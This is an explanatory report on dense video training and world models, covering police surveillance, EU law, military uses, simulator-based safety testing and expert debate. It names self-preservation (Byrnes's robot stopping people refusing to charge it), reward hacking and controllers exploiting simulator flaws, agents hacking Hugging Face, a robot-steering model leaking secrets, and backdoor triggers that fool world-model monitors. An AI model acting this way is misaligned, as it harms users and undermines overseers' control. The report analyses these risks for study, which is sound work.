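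WIRED reconstructed part of Flock's system from code the company sends to officers' browsers. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes a watch list that monitors part of a city and alerts officers when someone matching a description appears, such as a "person wearing scrubs". Near a hospital, that description would probably trigger alerts all day. The code also blocks search terms about race, ethnicity and religion. Since 404 Media found searches that mentioned race, either the blocks were added later or officers could get around them. TechRadar adds that officers have no real way to judge how inaccurate the results are.

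Flock is testing a more ambitious tool called OS Investigate, which searches for patterns of behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, 14 of the prompts that WIRED examined need no plate, name or physical description. One of them finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Flock didn't dispute the features but said only a small group of police partners was using the tool and it might change before release. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against this kind of surveillance, had already criticised the company for starting to flag "suspicious" movements.

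OS Investigate can combine scattered vehicle sightings with arrest records, emergency call logs and commercial databases, so it can expose someone's routine without a model that understands motion. Better video models would add detail to this surveillance.

Dallas police are buying more AI cameras that can detect crowds and recognise faces, but say they don't plan to use face recognition (Wood (2026), *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*). Because the cameras are capable of it, residents have to rely on the police to follow their own rules.

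Officers have abused simpler tools. The Next Web cites a Washington Post count of at least 50 law-enforcement officials accused or charged over misuse of license plate readers, some for allegedly stalking former partners. Flock's cameras were involved in 46 of the cases. In August 2026 the company cut its default storage period to seven days and announced automatic lockouts for unusual activity. The ACLU objects in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that places wanting to keep data longer only have to ask.

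### What vendors promise

Flock Safety claims more in its own material than the records show. *Flock FreeForm* advertises natural-language search and real-time alerts across an agency's own cameras and those that other agencies share. *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security* offers the same search to hospital and campus security teams, which would let them search for staff as well as visitors. These are sales claims, and they don't show how many hospitals use the product or how often it makes errors.

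The vendors Flock, Axon and Motorola Solutions are each trying to combine cameras, plate readers, emergency calls and other police data in one system, according to the ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026). Police use this kind of software in "real-time crime centers", and the experts in NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) consider it more worrying than plate readers alone.

The underlying AI has changed, but this seems to be due more to language models than to dense video. Stanley says that older video software could detect only a narrow set of objects and often performed poorly, while newer vision-language models can interpret both pictures and ordinary sentences. The searches that reporters have uncovered are mostly for clothing, objects and vehicles, which a model can learn about from captioned photographs. Dense video training would matter more for searches about movement,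 such as "person trying car doors".

It is less clear whether these systems reduce crime. Police credit Flock with helping to find missing people and violent suspects, but the 2022 review *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* found that the effectiveness of police surveillance tools was largely unstudied.

### From research papers to surveillance patents

A study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced how academic computer vision research contributes to surveillance. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which includes the publisher's summary, reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the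 papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

The study also found that papers often call people "objects". Birhane argues in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that this wording hides how much of the field involves surveillance.

These figures show that techniques for analysing people are central to computer vision, but they don't measure how many surveillance systems are in use. Many patents never lead to a product, and some uses of data about people are harmless, such as helping a car avoid pedestrians. Some of the fivefold rise may also reflect the growth of the field. The data end in 2020, before the current generation of video models, so the study can't show whether dense video training has strengthened the link.

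### Recording homes and workers

Training a video model also involves using recordings of people. Most of V-JEPA 2's training video came from two YouTube collections, one of tutorials and the other of general footage. People who posted a cooking lesson years ago probably didn't expect it to help train a robot.

To get closer views, some robot developers, including NVIDIA and Dyna Robotics, train on first-person footage of people working with their hands. A camera on a cleaner's head can also record the client's bedroom, medicine and children, and the cleaner can't consent to that for everyone else in the house.

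Zhang and colleagues explain why developers may keep more of this footage than they need. Privacy law usually requires companies to collect only what is necessary for a purpose, but the developer of a simulator may not know which details matter until partway through building the model. Workers could also lose out as firms record how a crane operator makes a lift, because the skill moves from the operator to the firm that owns the model.

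Robots can keep recording after they reach a home or workplace. Clark describes a security study of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, which found that the robot sent data about its state and sensors to outside servers without explicit consent. Anyone on the same local network could also extract its audio and video streams. The study shows how a household robot could become a surveillance device without any advance in its AI, though it doesn't establish that anyone used these recordings for training.

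### European limits on biometric identification

European Union law restricts identifying people more tightly than watching them. Article 5 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces, bans police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places by their faces or other biometric data. It allows three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
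- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned use, in which police install face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

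The ban has large gaps. It does not cover a shop that uses face recognition to detect crime on its own behalf, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* explains that it also does not cover identifying someone from a recording after they have probably left the place. Both uses count as high-risk, which brings other duties, but the European Union has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay probably applies to the rule that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

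Dense video could bring more systems under the biometric rules, because the Act's definition of biometric data includes gait. The rules would cover a model that identified people by their walk, even if it never analyzed their faces. But software that searches for a "man in blue shirt" or warns that someone is about to climb a fence doesn't identify the person, so the ban on real-time identification probably doesn't apply to it.

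Article 5 also bans AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could still use video to measure how fast people work, subject to other laws. Another clause bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. That ban probably doesn't cover scraping videos to teach a general model about motion, although data-protection law still applies.

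### Navigation, targeting and rehearsal

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Zhang and colleagues discuss several possible military uses of world models but name no fielded military system that relies on dense video training. *Computer Vision Insights*, from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes a focus on turning research into "field-deployable mission capabilities", but this is a sales ambition, not evidence of deployment. Armed forces rarely publish what data their systems were trained on, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

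Navigation is probably the most direct use. A drone that loses its satellite signal and radio link has to find its way by camera, and a model that predicts how each movement will change the view could help it choose a route. The navigation experiment by Tong and colleagues suggests that ordinary video can help with this, but it didn't test fast flight, smoke or an enemy trying to mislead the camera.

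Targeting uses many of the same steps as police surveillance and has the same problem with false alarms. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers, and its software makes errors at the same rates as the crowd detector. On average it would flag 9.9 launchers and 9.9 other vehicles, so half of the vehicles it flagged would not be launchers. Launchers are 1,000 times as common here as attackers were in the crowd, but a false alarm could kill someone rather than waste a guard's time. Decoys and camouflage would raise the error rates, and internet video probably gives a model few examples of either to learn from. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker who corrupted a world model's representation of its surroundings could misdirect a strike.

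World models could let militaries build simulated battlefields for rehearsal more quickly. Zhang and colleagues expect this to help countries with little combat experience test their plans, and to let allies train together remotely. They also warn of "false readiness", where a plan works in simulation but fails in the field, just as a car trained in a simulator that understates skidding may fail on a wet road. Most military exercises would also need simulated worlds that stay coherent for longer. Zhang and colleagues note that Genie 3's worlds stayed coherent for only a few minutes at its release in 2025, and Genie 4 still has trouble in longer sessions.

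Faster autonomous systems could also make a crisis harder to control. Two armies might leave different decisions to machines, and each would keep its arrangements secret. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither side would then know how the other's systems would respond to a warning or a sudden movement, which could lead to escalation neither intended.

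## Safety tests of video models and safety tests run inside them

Developers already test robots and self-driving cars inside video models, where they can stage dangerous situations that are too rare or risky to stage in reality. These tests have found real hazards, and developers can often use them to identify the best of several robot controllers. The tests are much less reliable for predicting how and when a controller will fail, so passing them is weak evidence of safety. It is less clear whether developers test general-purpose models for the dangerous physical skills that video training might add.

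### Gemini robots inside Veo

Google DeepMind compared its simulated robot tests with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes the simulator, a version of Veo 2 trained further on robot recordings. Given the current scene and a sequence of planned arm positions, the model predicts what the robot's four cameras will record. The robot's controller chooses the next movements from those predicted images, and the model predicts again. Each run lasts eight seconds, and people judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.

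The team first tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller on ordinary tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. Its ranking may be less reliable when the differences between versions are small. With 80 real trials per version, a measured success rate near 50% could be off by about 11 percentage points either way.

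To test unfamiliar scenes, the team edited pictures to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up, then rebuilt the scenes in the laboratory. For the best controller, the simulator ranked these changes by difficulty nearly correctly. Soft toys mattered least and new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is based on only four kinds of change, and unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The videos also helped to explain failures, such as when the arm was told to move a pink brush but went for a more familiar banana.

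The team then used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. They kept only scenes that contained a hazard and where neither the picture nor the instruction alone showed what would be safe. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

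Engineers can check a hazard found this way on a real robot, so it is useful even if the simulator is unreliable, but a clean result is harder to check. The study gives examples of hazards but no rates, so it doesn't show how many alarms were false or how many real dangers the simulator missed. It probably misses some that involve contact between grippers and objects, which the model still simulates poorly. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An eight-second run also can't reveal a slow danger, such as a plastic tub melting on a warm stove. Google DeepMind had also removed unsafe content from Veo's original training data. If that included footage of injuries, the model may have learned little about the accidents that safety testers most need it to predict.

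### Predicting how a robot fails

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even closer agreement between simulated and real success, with a correlation of 0.983 across six controllers, each tested in 90 real sessions. But the researchers gave the world model each controller's full sequence of movements in advance, so the controllers never reacted to generated images. When a controller does react, an early error in the video can lead it to choose a different movement, and the simulation drifts further from reality.

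In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let the controllers react and also checked whether the failures were realistic. They ran five controllers on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional physics simulator, then in seven world models. For each task, they measured how well each world model reproduced the differences between controllers in success rate and in the stage at which they failed, such as grasping or placing. The table shows the average correlations. Its first row compares two runs of the physics simulator.

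| Simulator | Success rate | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

DW05 was the best at distinguishing good controllers from bad ones, but its predictions of where each would fail were almost useless. An engineer who relied on it might spend months improving a robot's grip when the problem was how it put things down. The success-rate correlations are far below 0.983 partly because this test is harder. Three of the five controllers are versions of π0.5 trained on different amounts of data, and errors average out less when controllers are compared one task at a time.

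The world models also made the controllers look less fragile than they were. The researchers chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a controller's success rate in the physics simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model predicted too small a difference. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20° cut success in the simulator from 100% to zero. Two world models predicted a fall of only 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. Choosing pairs for their large differences could have exaggerated the problem, but the researchers measured the simulator's success rates again before making the comparison.

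The direction of the error matters for safety. Veo underestimated how often robots would succeed, but other models have overestimated it. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on real robots, although the researchers did only five real runs of each controller per task. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline world model showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed in a physics simulator. Its predicted success rates were off by 12.9 points on average, and a new training method cut the average error to 7.1 points. An AI judge can further inflate the success rate. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives three examples in which GPT-4o scored a video as a success or near-success although the scene had hardly changed.

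### Self-driving cars

Simulation is even more useful for self-driving cars, because dangerous events on the road are rare and often unsafe to repeat. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3 that generates camera images and matching lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can add a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way to a scene. They can also change a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. That depends on how the other drivers would have reacted, which the recording can't show.

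Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how often the simulator is right. The British company Wayve has released a similar model, GAIA-3, which it says was built specifically to evaluate driving systems (James, 2025).

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared the plans that driving software made from real camera frames with those it made from simulated versions of the same frames. The car's planned position four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 cm, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of frames, so the simulated images were realistic enough for the software. The comparison doesn't show whether the simulated world responds correctly when the car does something new. The differing decisions in the remaining 1% of frames could also be serious if they include moments when someone steps into the road.

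### Training and testing in the same flawed model

Stopping distances show how dangerous it could be to train and test a car in a simulator that understates skidding. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the friction between tyres and road, and *g* is gravity. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it stops in about 16 metres if friction is 0.7, as on a dry road, but needs 29 metres if friction is 0.4, as on a slippery wet one.

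If a simulator shows rain but gives the road the grip of a dry one, a car that starts braking 20 metres from a pedestrian could stop with more than three metres to spare in the simulator but hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h on a real wet road. A car trained in that simulator would also learn to drive about a third too fast in the wet, because the highest speed from which it can stop in a given distance rises with the square root of friction. The mistake would show up in braking distances measured on a wet test track, but not in another ten thousand runs in the same simulator.

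Such errors may be rare in ordinary use, but they can become common when a controller is trained in the simulator. A controller that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earns a high score, and the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that this can include exploiting the simulator's mistakes. For example, a robot might learn to rely on a physically impossible contact.

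In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models get vehicle dynamics right. They combined a street renderer and a validated vehicle physics simulator to create 10,080 scenarios, covering every combination of vehicle, friction, manoeuvre, speed, place and lighting. They estimated the vehicle's movement in videos from 12 models. Ten models came within 20% of the correct videos' score for the vehicle's path. None reached 92% of the correct videos' score for dynamics, which covers whether the tyres could produce the acceleration shown and whether changes in conditions such as friction affect the motion by the right amount. Visual quality was only weakly related to these results. The combined score doesn't show the error in a model's stopping distances in metres, so a developer would still need to measure that directly.

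The driver and the simulator can also share a model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one foundation model that underlies its driving software, its simulator and a "critic" that evaluates the driving. All three may therefore share some mistakes, though not necessarily all of them. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles should have exposed the common ones. Real driving is much less useful for finding mistakes about events too rare to have happened yet, and those events are a major reason for using a simulator.

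The Stanford HAI brief by Zhang and colleagues points out that the best simulator for a self-driving shuttle is often the vendor's own, because simulating the shuttle well depends on private details of its sensors and known failures. A city that buys the shuttle may therefore have to rely on the vendor both to build it and to show that it is safe.

### What a simulator should have to prove

Engineers can check a conventional simulator's equations and measure its errors. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that a learned simulator should have to earn similar trust. They propose five levels, and a simulator must pass each one before moving to the next:

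- Level 0: the video is coherent and looks realistic.
- Level 1: different actions lead to suitably different outcomes.
- Level 2: the developer states the conditions and length of run for which the simulator is valid, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them.
- Level 3: testers can tell the simulator's failures from the controller's.
- Level 4: within the stated limits, success in simulation predicts success in reality.

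A simulated result would count as evidence of safety only at level 4. The Veo study has the real-world comparison needed for level 4, but it describes no way to detect and refuse scenes that the simulator can't handle, so it would not reach level 2.

The researchers tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that produced better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions. The comparison covers only two models, but it agrees with the weak link between appearance and dynamics that Wang and colleagues found.

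Level 2 matters because most of the driving recordings that developers collect show people driving sensibly, so a model has few examples of what follows a reckless manoeuvre. A bad controller may choose such manoeuvres often, which makes the simulator least reliable at testing the controllers that should fail. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a safety engineer needs to know what would happen to this car if visibility got worse, which is a question at Pearl's level of intervention.

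In July 2026, the HAI brief concluded that no benchmark gave policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. *WorldFailBench* and *VehDyn*, which came out later, test some of what was missing. Neither shows what score would be good enough to put a robot in a home or a car on the road.

### Faults in driving scenes and robot control

For *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated driving and robot scenes with six video models and identified five kinds of fault to look for: distorted images, objects that suddenly appear or change, broken traffic rules, broken physics, and failure to follow instructions. In one video, a car emerged from the back of a truck. In another, traffic lights floated in the air.

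The review doesn't count how often these faults occurred. AI judges scored each kind of fault from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic, and the six models averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. Vista did worst on traffic rules, with 1.9. These scores are a weak basis for ranking the models, because the clips differed greatly in length and AI judges often disagree with people about physics.

The review does give rates for robot controllers. In a simulator, Octo moved the correct object in 47.9% of 288 example tasks but in only 16% of 75 tasks with new instructions, and it completed none of the new tasks. RT-1-X, another controller that imitates recorded actions, moved the correct object more often in the new tasks than in the examples (29.3% against 16.5%), but put it in the right place in only 4% of the new tasks. Physical faults, such as collisions, occurred in about 5% of tasks for each controller.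 A third system, RoboGen, had such faults in five of only 11 tasks (45.5%).

These rates are weak evidence about the risks of dense video training today. The review's definition of "world model" is broad enough to include Octo and RT-1-X, which choose actions without predicting video. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the Cosmos model in the review predates Cosmos 3.

### Deliberate attacks

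Someone could also make a world model wrong on purpose. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this, including corrupting the training data, interfering with a sensor, giving the system misleading instructions and altering its stored memories. These are familiar kinds of attack, but they can do more damage when a machine plans with a world model. A small error about the present can grow over a long rollout, and the machine may then choose a dangerous plan because the model predicts a safe outcome.

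An attacker may train a model to misbehave only when a particular object or situation appears, so it performs well in every test that doesn't include that trigger. If a developer then uses the model to generate training videos for robots, the fault can spread to controllers that were never trained on the original corrupted data. Dense video datasets are hard to inspect, since one person watching eight hours a day would need about 340 years to watch a million hours of footage.

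A world model that checks another system's actions needs protection too. Liu and colleagues call it a "predictive safety illusion" when a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look safe. This could affect any monitor that relies on predicted frames, including the kind that reduced hazards in the robot trials described earlier. The survey recommends measuring how often a system accepts an unsafe plan, how often it predicts safety before a harmful outcome, and how long it takes to recover. Many of the attacks come from research on other kinds of AI, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

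### Tests for dangerous physical skills

Most of these tests check whether a robot or its simulator makes mistakes. A developer also needs to know whether video training has made a general-purpose model better at something dangerous, such as controlling a robot arm precisely or using a phone camera to coach a novice through laboratory work.

The ASIMOV benchmarks, which Google has used on its Gemini Robotics reasoning models, come closest among the tests that the Veo study describes. They draw on real scenes and hospital injury reports, and the second version adds video and questions about physical limits. But they test whether a model recognises danger, not whether it could help someone cause harm. They also aren't interactive, so the model never has to respond to the results of its own advice.

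Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for, have concentrated on skills other than robot control and live coaching of physical tasks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but had no separate category for physical manipulation. Laboratory coaching would fall under the biological and chemical category, but tests of that subject don't necessarily cover live video. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about laboratory problems using text and images, so a model could do well on it and still fail to notice through a camera that someone is holding a pipette incorrectly. It is unclear whether any developer tests for live coaching of this kind, or tests robot control as a dangerous capability.

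Outside researchers have measured some of the relevant robot skills. GPT-6 Astra's weakness at precise movements on RoboDojo suggests that it is not yet dangerous as a direct controller of robot arms. But testing it alone could be misleading, because a general-purpose model can also direct a more precise controller, such as VPP2. Dangerous-capability tests should therefore let the model direct the best publicly downloadable robot controller.

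To test laboratory coaching, a developer could ask untrained volunteers to carry out a harmless procedure that needs similar hand skills. One group would get written advice from the model, a second could also send it photographs, and a third would get live coaching by camera. Repeating the live test with a version of the model trained without dense video would show how much that training contributed. The experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 20% with written advice to 35% with live coaching.

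## Expert arguments about how much the risk changes

No published study seems to have compared the dangerous abilities of otherwise identical models with and without dense video, so estimates of how much the risk changes rest partly on expert argument. The most convincing argument is that language-based agents already pose most of the risk in software and persuasion, and that dense video would mainly increase harms that require skilled movement. LeCun's case that developers can make video-trained planners safe depends on specifying what a capable machine must not do, which is still an unsolved problem.

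### LeCun's case for guardrails

LeCun holds that highly capable AI has to learn from observation as well as text. In slides for an April 2026 lecture, he estimates that a language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The estimate for the child assumes 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres, each carrying a byte a second.

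The comparison depends heavily on the unit used to measure data. If a second of video is worth about 30 text tokens, as *Will we run out of data?* assumes, the child has seen the equivalent of 1.7 billion tokens, and LeCun's language model has read about 17,000 times as many. Children also intervene in the world as well as watching it. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe eight-month-olds who keep throwing toys off a highchair to see them fall. LeCun's design allows for intervention because his world models take actions as inputs. He doesn't think these models should be video generators.

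His safety argument starts from a contrast between two kinds of agent. In his account, a language-based agent goes straight from a situation to an action, without predicting the result. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "might be dangerous". His company, AMI Labs, is instead developing systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". The diagrams in his slides amount to a search for the actions that minimise

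*T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the predicted states, *T* is the distance from the goal and *G* is a penalty for danger. For a robot carrying a knife to a counter, *T* might be the distance to the counter, and *G* might rise steeply whenever the blade comes within half a metre of a person. The attraction is that the penalty applies every time the robot plans, so a clever instruction can't talk the robot out of it.

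LeCun compares the remaining risk to that of air travel, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He also credits automatic emergency braking with a 40% cut in frontal collisions in Europe. But a collision is a harm that engineers can define, and they made aircraft safer partly by studying crashes. These approaches don't help much with a harm that nobody has thought to define, or one too large to learn from afterwards.

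Recent incidents haven't changed LeCun's mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes and calls such incidents "totally preventable", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In Seoul in October, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control these risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). Yet he also told Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. If that is true, it isn't clear why they would build guardrails more carefully than they built sandboxes.

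### Byrnes's reply

LeCun's 2022 paper proposes an AI design in which a fixed "intrinsic cost" module computes the machine's discomfort as a single number. LeCun suggests that the module could include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as pleasure at human joy. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that this design might lead to capable AI, and even to safe AI, but argues that nobody knows what to put in the module.

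Byrnes thinks the selfish drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing interference help with almost any goal.

Drives meant to make an AI kind may not work either. Byrnes imagines people labelling video frames according to whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Developers then train a network to predict the labels and stop updating it. A machine scored by this network could get a perfect score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it, or by making videos that fool the network. More video might make the network better at recognising pain, but a planner that searches for high scores will also find cases the network wrongly scores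 highly.

The planner in V-JEPA 2 shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose one candidate action in 1,000 is dangerous but looks safe to the guardrail. The planner draws 800 candidates in its first round, so there is a 55% chance that it draws at least one such action. If that action is also the fastest way to the goal, the planner will sample more like it in later rounds. Latent prediction could add to the risk, because a guardrail can only penalise what the predicted state contains, and JEPA models are designed to drop details they can't predict, which may include a toddler's next step.

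*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design. It says the result would not be provably safe, but that the same is true of training on human feedback and most other approaches. This comparison is a fair response to the charge that LeCun's design is unusually dangerous, but it doesn't support his claim that the design is safe.

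LeCun has also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a drive. It applies to machines that can make long-term plans and have enough freedom to carry them out. A robot arm that plans only one small movement ahead has neither, and engineers can define its guardrails as limits on distance and force. The problem becomes serious as planners look further ahead and take on more general goals, and AMI Labs is trying to build planners that do both.

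### The case for new physical risks

*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, published in mid-2026 by the founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit, argues that AI safety research has neglected robots. By its count, companies building general-purpose robots and the models that run them have raised more than $18.7 billion, while dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". The founders worry mainly about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. They are less worried about clumsy robots, because nobody would buy them.

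One of the best arguments from experts who think the risk increases is that safeguards are harder to enforce on a robot than on a hosted chatbot. A company that hosts a chatbot can monitor its users and block them. But a robot has to keep working if its connection drops in the middle of a movement, so its model will often run on board, where an owner or a hacker could remove the safeguards.

The founders also doubt that safeguards for language models will carry over to robots. They cite a test in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material and handed it to the user, although the same model refuses to reveal secrets in text. This is a real failure, but a language model was controlling the robot, so better training of language models might fix it.

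Zhang and colleagues think current rules leave a different gap. The rules concern what language models say and what agents may do, but developers can also use a world model in place of reality to train or test another machine. Someone therefore has to check that the simulated world is accurate enough for that purpose.

The main reply is that product safety law already covers physical harm. A regulator that tests a finished car on a wet track doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. Zhang and colleagues accept that existing regimes for vehicles, medical devices and industrial robots will cover many uses. Their argument is strongest for events too rare or dangerous to stage, where a simulator may provide most of the evidence.

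Both groups assume that capable robots will soon be common, though the institute concedes that, for now, a frontier AI system could more easily get people to do physical work than control a robot. Neither argument depends on dense video, because a robot controller that learned from captioned images and human demonstrations would raise most of the same problems.

### Appearance and misplaced trust

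Sceptics argue that video models learn what the world looks like, not how it works, so the most immediate danger is that people will trust them too much. Zhang and colleagues call this the "visual plausibility trap". A generated building can look sound but be structurally unstable, and an official may approve a system after a convincing demonstration.

The evidence supports the warning about trust better than the claim about appearances. Some video generators learned the timing of a swinging lamp well enough to reproduce it for new rod lengths, and robots with video-trained controllers can handle some objects they have not practised with.

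How much harm an unreliable model can do depends on who is using it, though sceptics also tend to assume it is fairly harmless. A household robot that fails four times in ten is useless, but an attacker with cheap drones may be satisfied if six in ten reach their targets. Misuse could therefore become practical before ordinary use does.

Better models won't necessarily reduce misplaced trust. Engineers will probably check a simulator that is wrong one time in ten, but they may stop checking one that is wrong one time in 10,000. That simulator would still be wrong 100 times in a million runs.

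### What language agents can already do

Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come from language-based agents, which can already write software, plan long tasks and persuade people. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami's airport to stage a "catastrophic accident". He waited for a truck that never came, then went home. If the allegation is true, a chatbot with no physical skills got someone to begin a violent act.

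The table compares what such agents can do with what dense video might add.

| Task | Language-based agents now | What dense video might add |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Have done so without being told to | Very little |
| Getting people to do physical work | Can persuade and give instructions | Live coaching through a camera |
| Controlling a robot arm | Can choose the steps, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 4% of RoboDojo's precise tasks | Finer control: VPP2 succeeded at 35% |
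| Watching people | Can search footage by description and combine records | Recognising and predicting movements |
| Maintaining their own hardware | Need people | Robots that could do some of the work, if they became far more reliable |

The first row needs a qualification because LeCun disputes that the Hugging Face agents acted on their own initiative. He says they did "exactly what they've been asked to do". This hardly matters for the comparison with video, because the agents had the skill either way.

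Dense video matters most when poor movement is the main limit on what an agent can do. Suppose an agent chooses the right plan 90% of the time, but its controller can carry out only 4% of plans. It succeeds about 4% of the time, and perfect planning would barely help. A controller that carries out 35% of plans would raise its success rate to about 32%. But if the agent can hire someone who does the job reliably, a better controller adds little.

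The claim that language agents carry most of the risk depends on people remaining available to do the physical work. That is a reasonable assumption for most crimes today, but less reasonable for an AI system trying to operate without human support or an attack that needs thousands of machines to move at once.

### Video as a use for spare compute

A few people concerned about AI risk welcome spending on video generators. They argue that video can use almost unlimited compute, and that this compute might otherwise go into more dangerous research, such as using language models to automate AI development.

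The argument relies on the doubtful assumptions that a company has a fixed amount of compute and that video won't lead to anything dangerous. A company with a popular video product or a profitable robot could buy more processors and gain more political influence. If video turns out to be a route to highly capable AI, diverting compute to it would speed up the development of such AI instead of delaying it.

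Training on video also diverts little compute at present. To divert as much as Grok-3 used in training, a company would have to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 15 million hours of dense video, and that model might itself be risky. Serving generated video to millions of users could absorb more compute, but would reduce risk only if the company couldn't buy more processors.

### Imitating people from first-person video

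Another proposal is to use dense video to make AI safer. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* suggests that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras for 14 hours a day for five years. Developers would then train a model to predict what each person does next, given everything that person has experienced so far. Barcari, Gamez and Grig (2024) pursue a related idea in *Recording First-person Experiences to Build a New Type of Foundation Model*, partly because they expect internet data to run out.

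The lifelogging proposal claims three safety benefits:

- The model's values would be no worse than those of the people it copied.
- Its intelligence would be limited to roughly human level, at least at first.
- Developers could choose to copy people who want to work on AI safety.

The proposal's estimated cost is $1.37 million, including $300,000 for running the project, or $60,000 a year to manage 1,000 people. The budget includes no pay for the volunteers. Paying them $1 an hour would add $25.6 million. Training would cost far more. One pass through the 25.6 million hours of video at 24 frames a second, with the same 100-billion-parameter model, would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.7 times the compute used for Grok-3.

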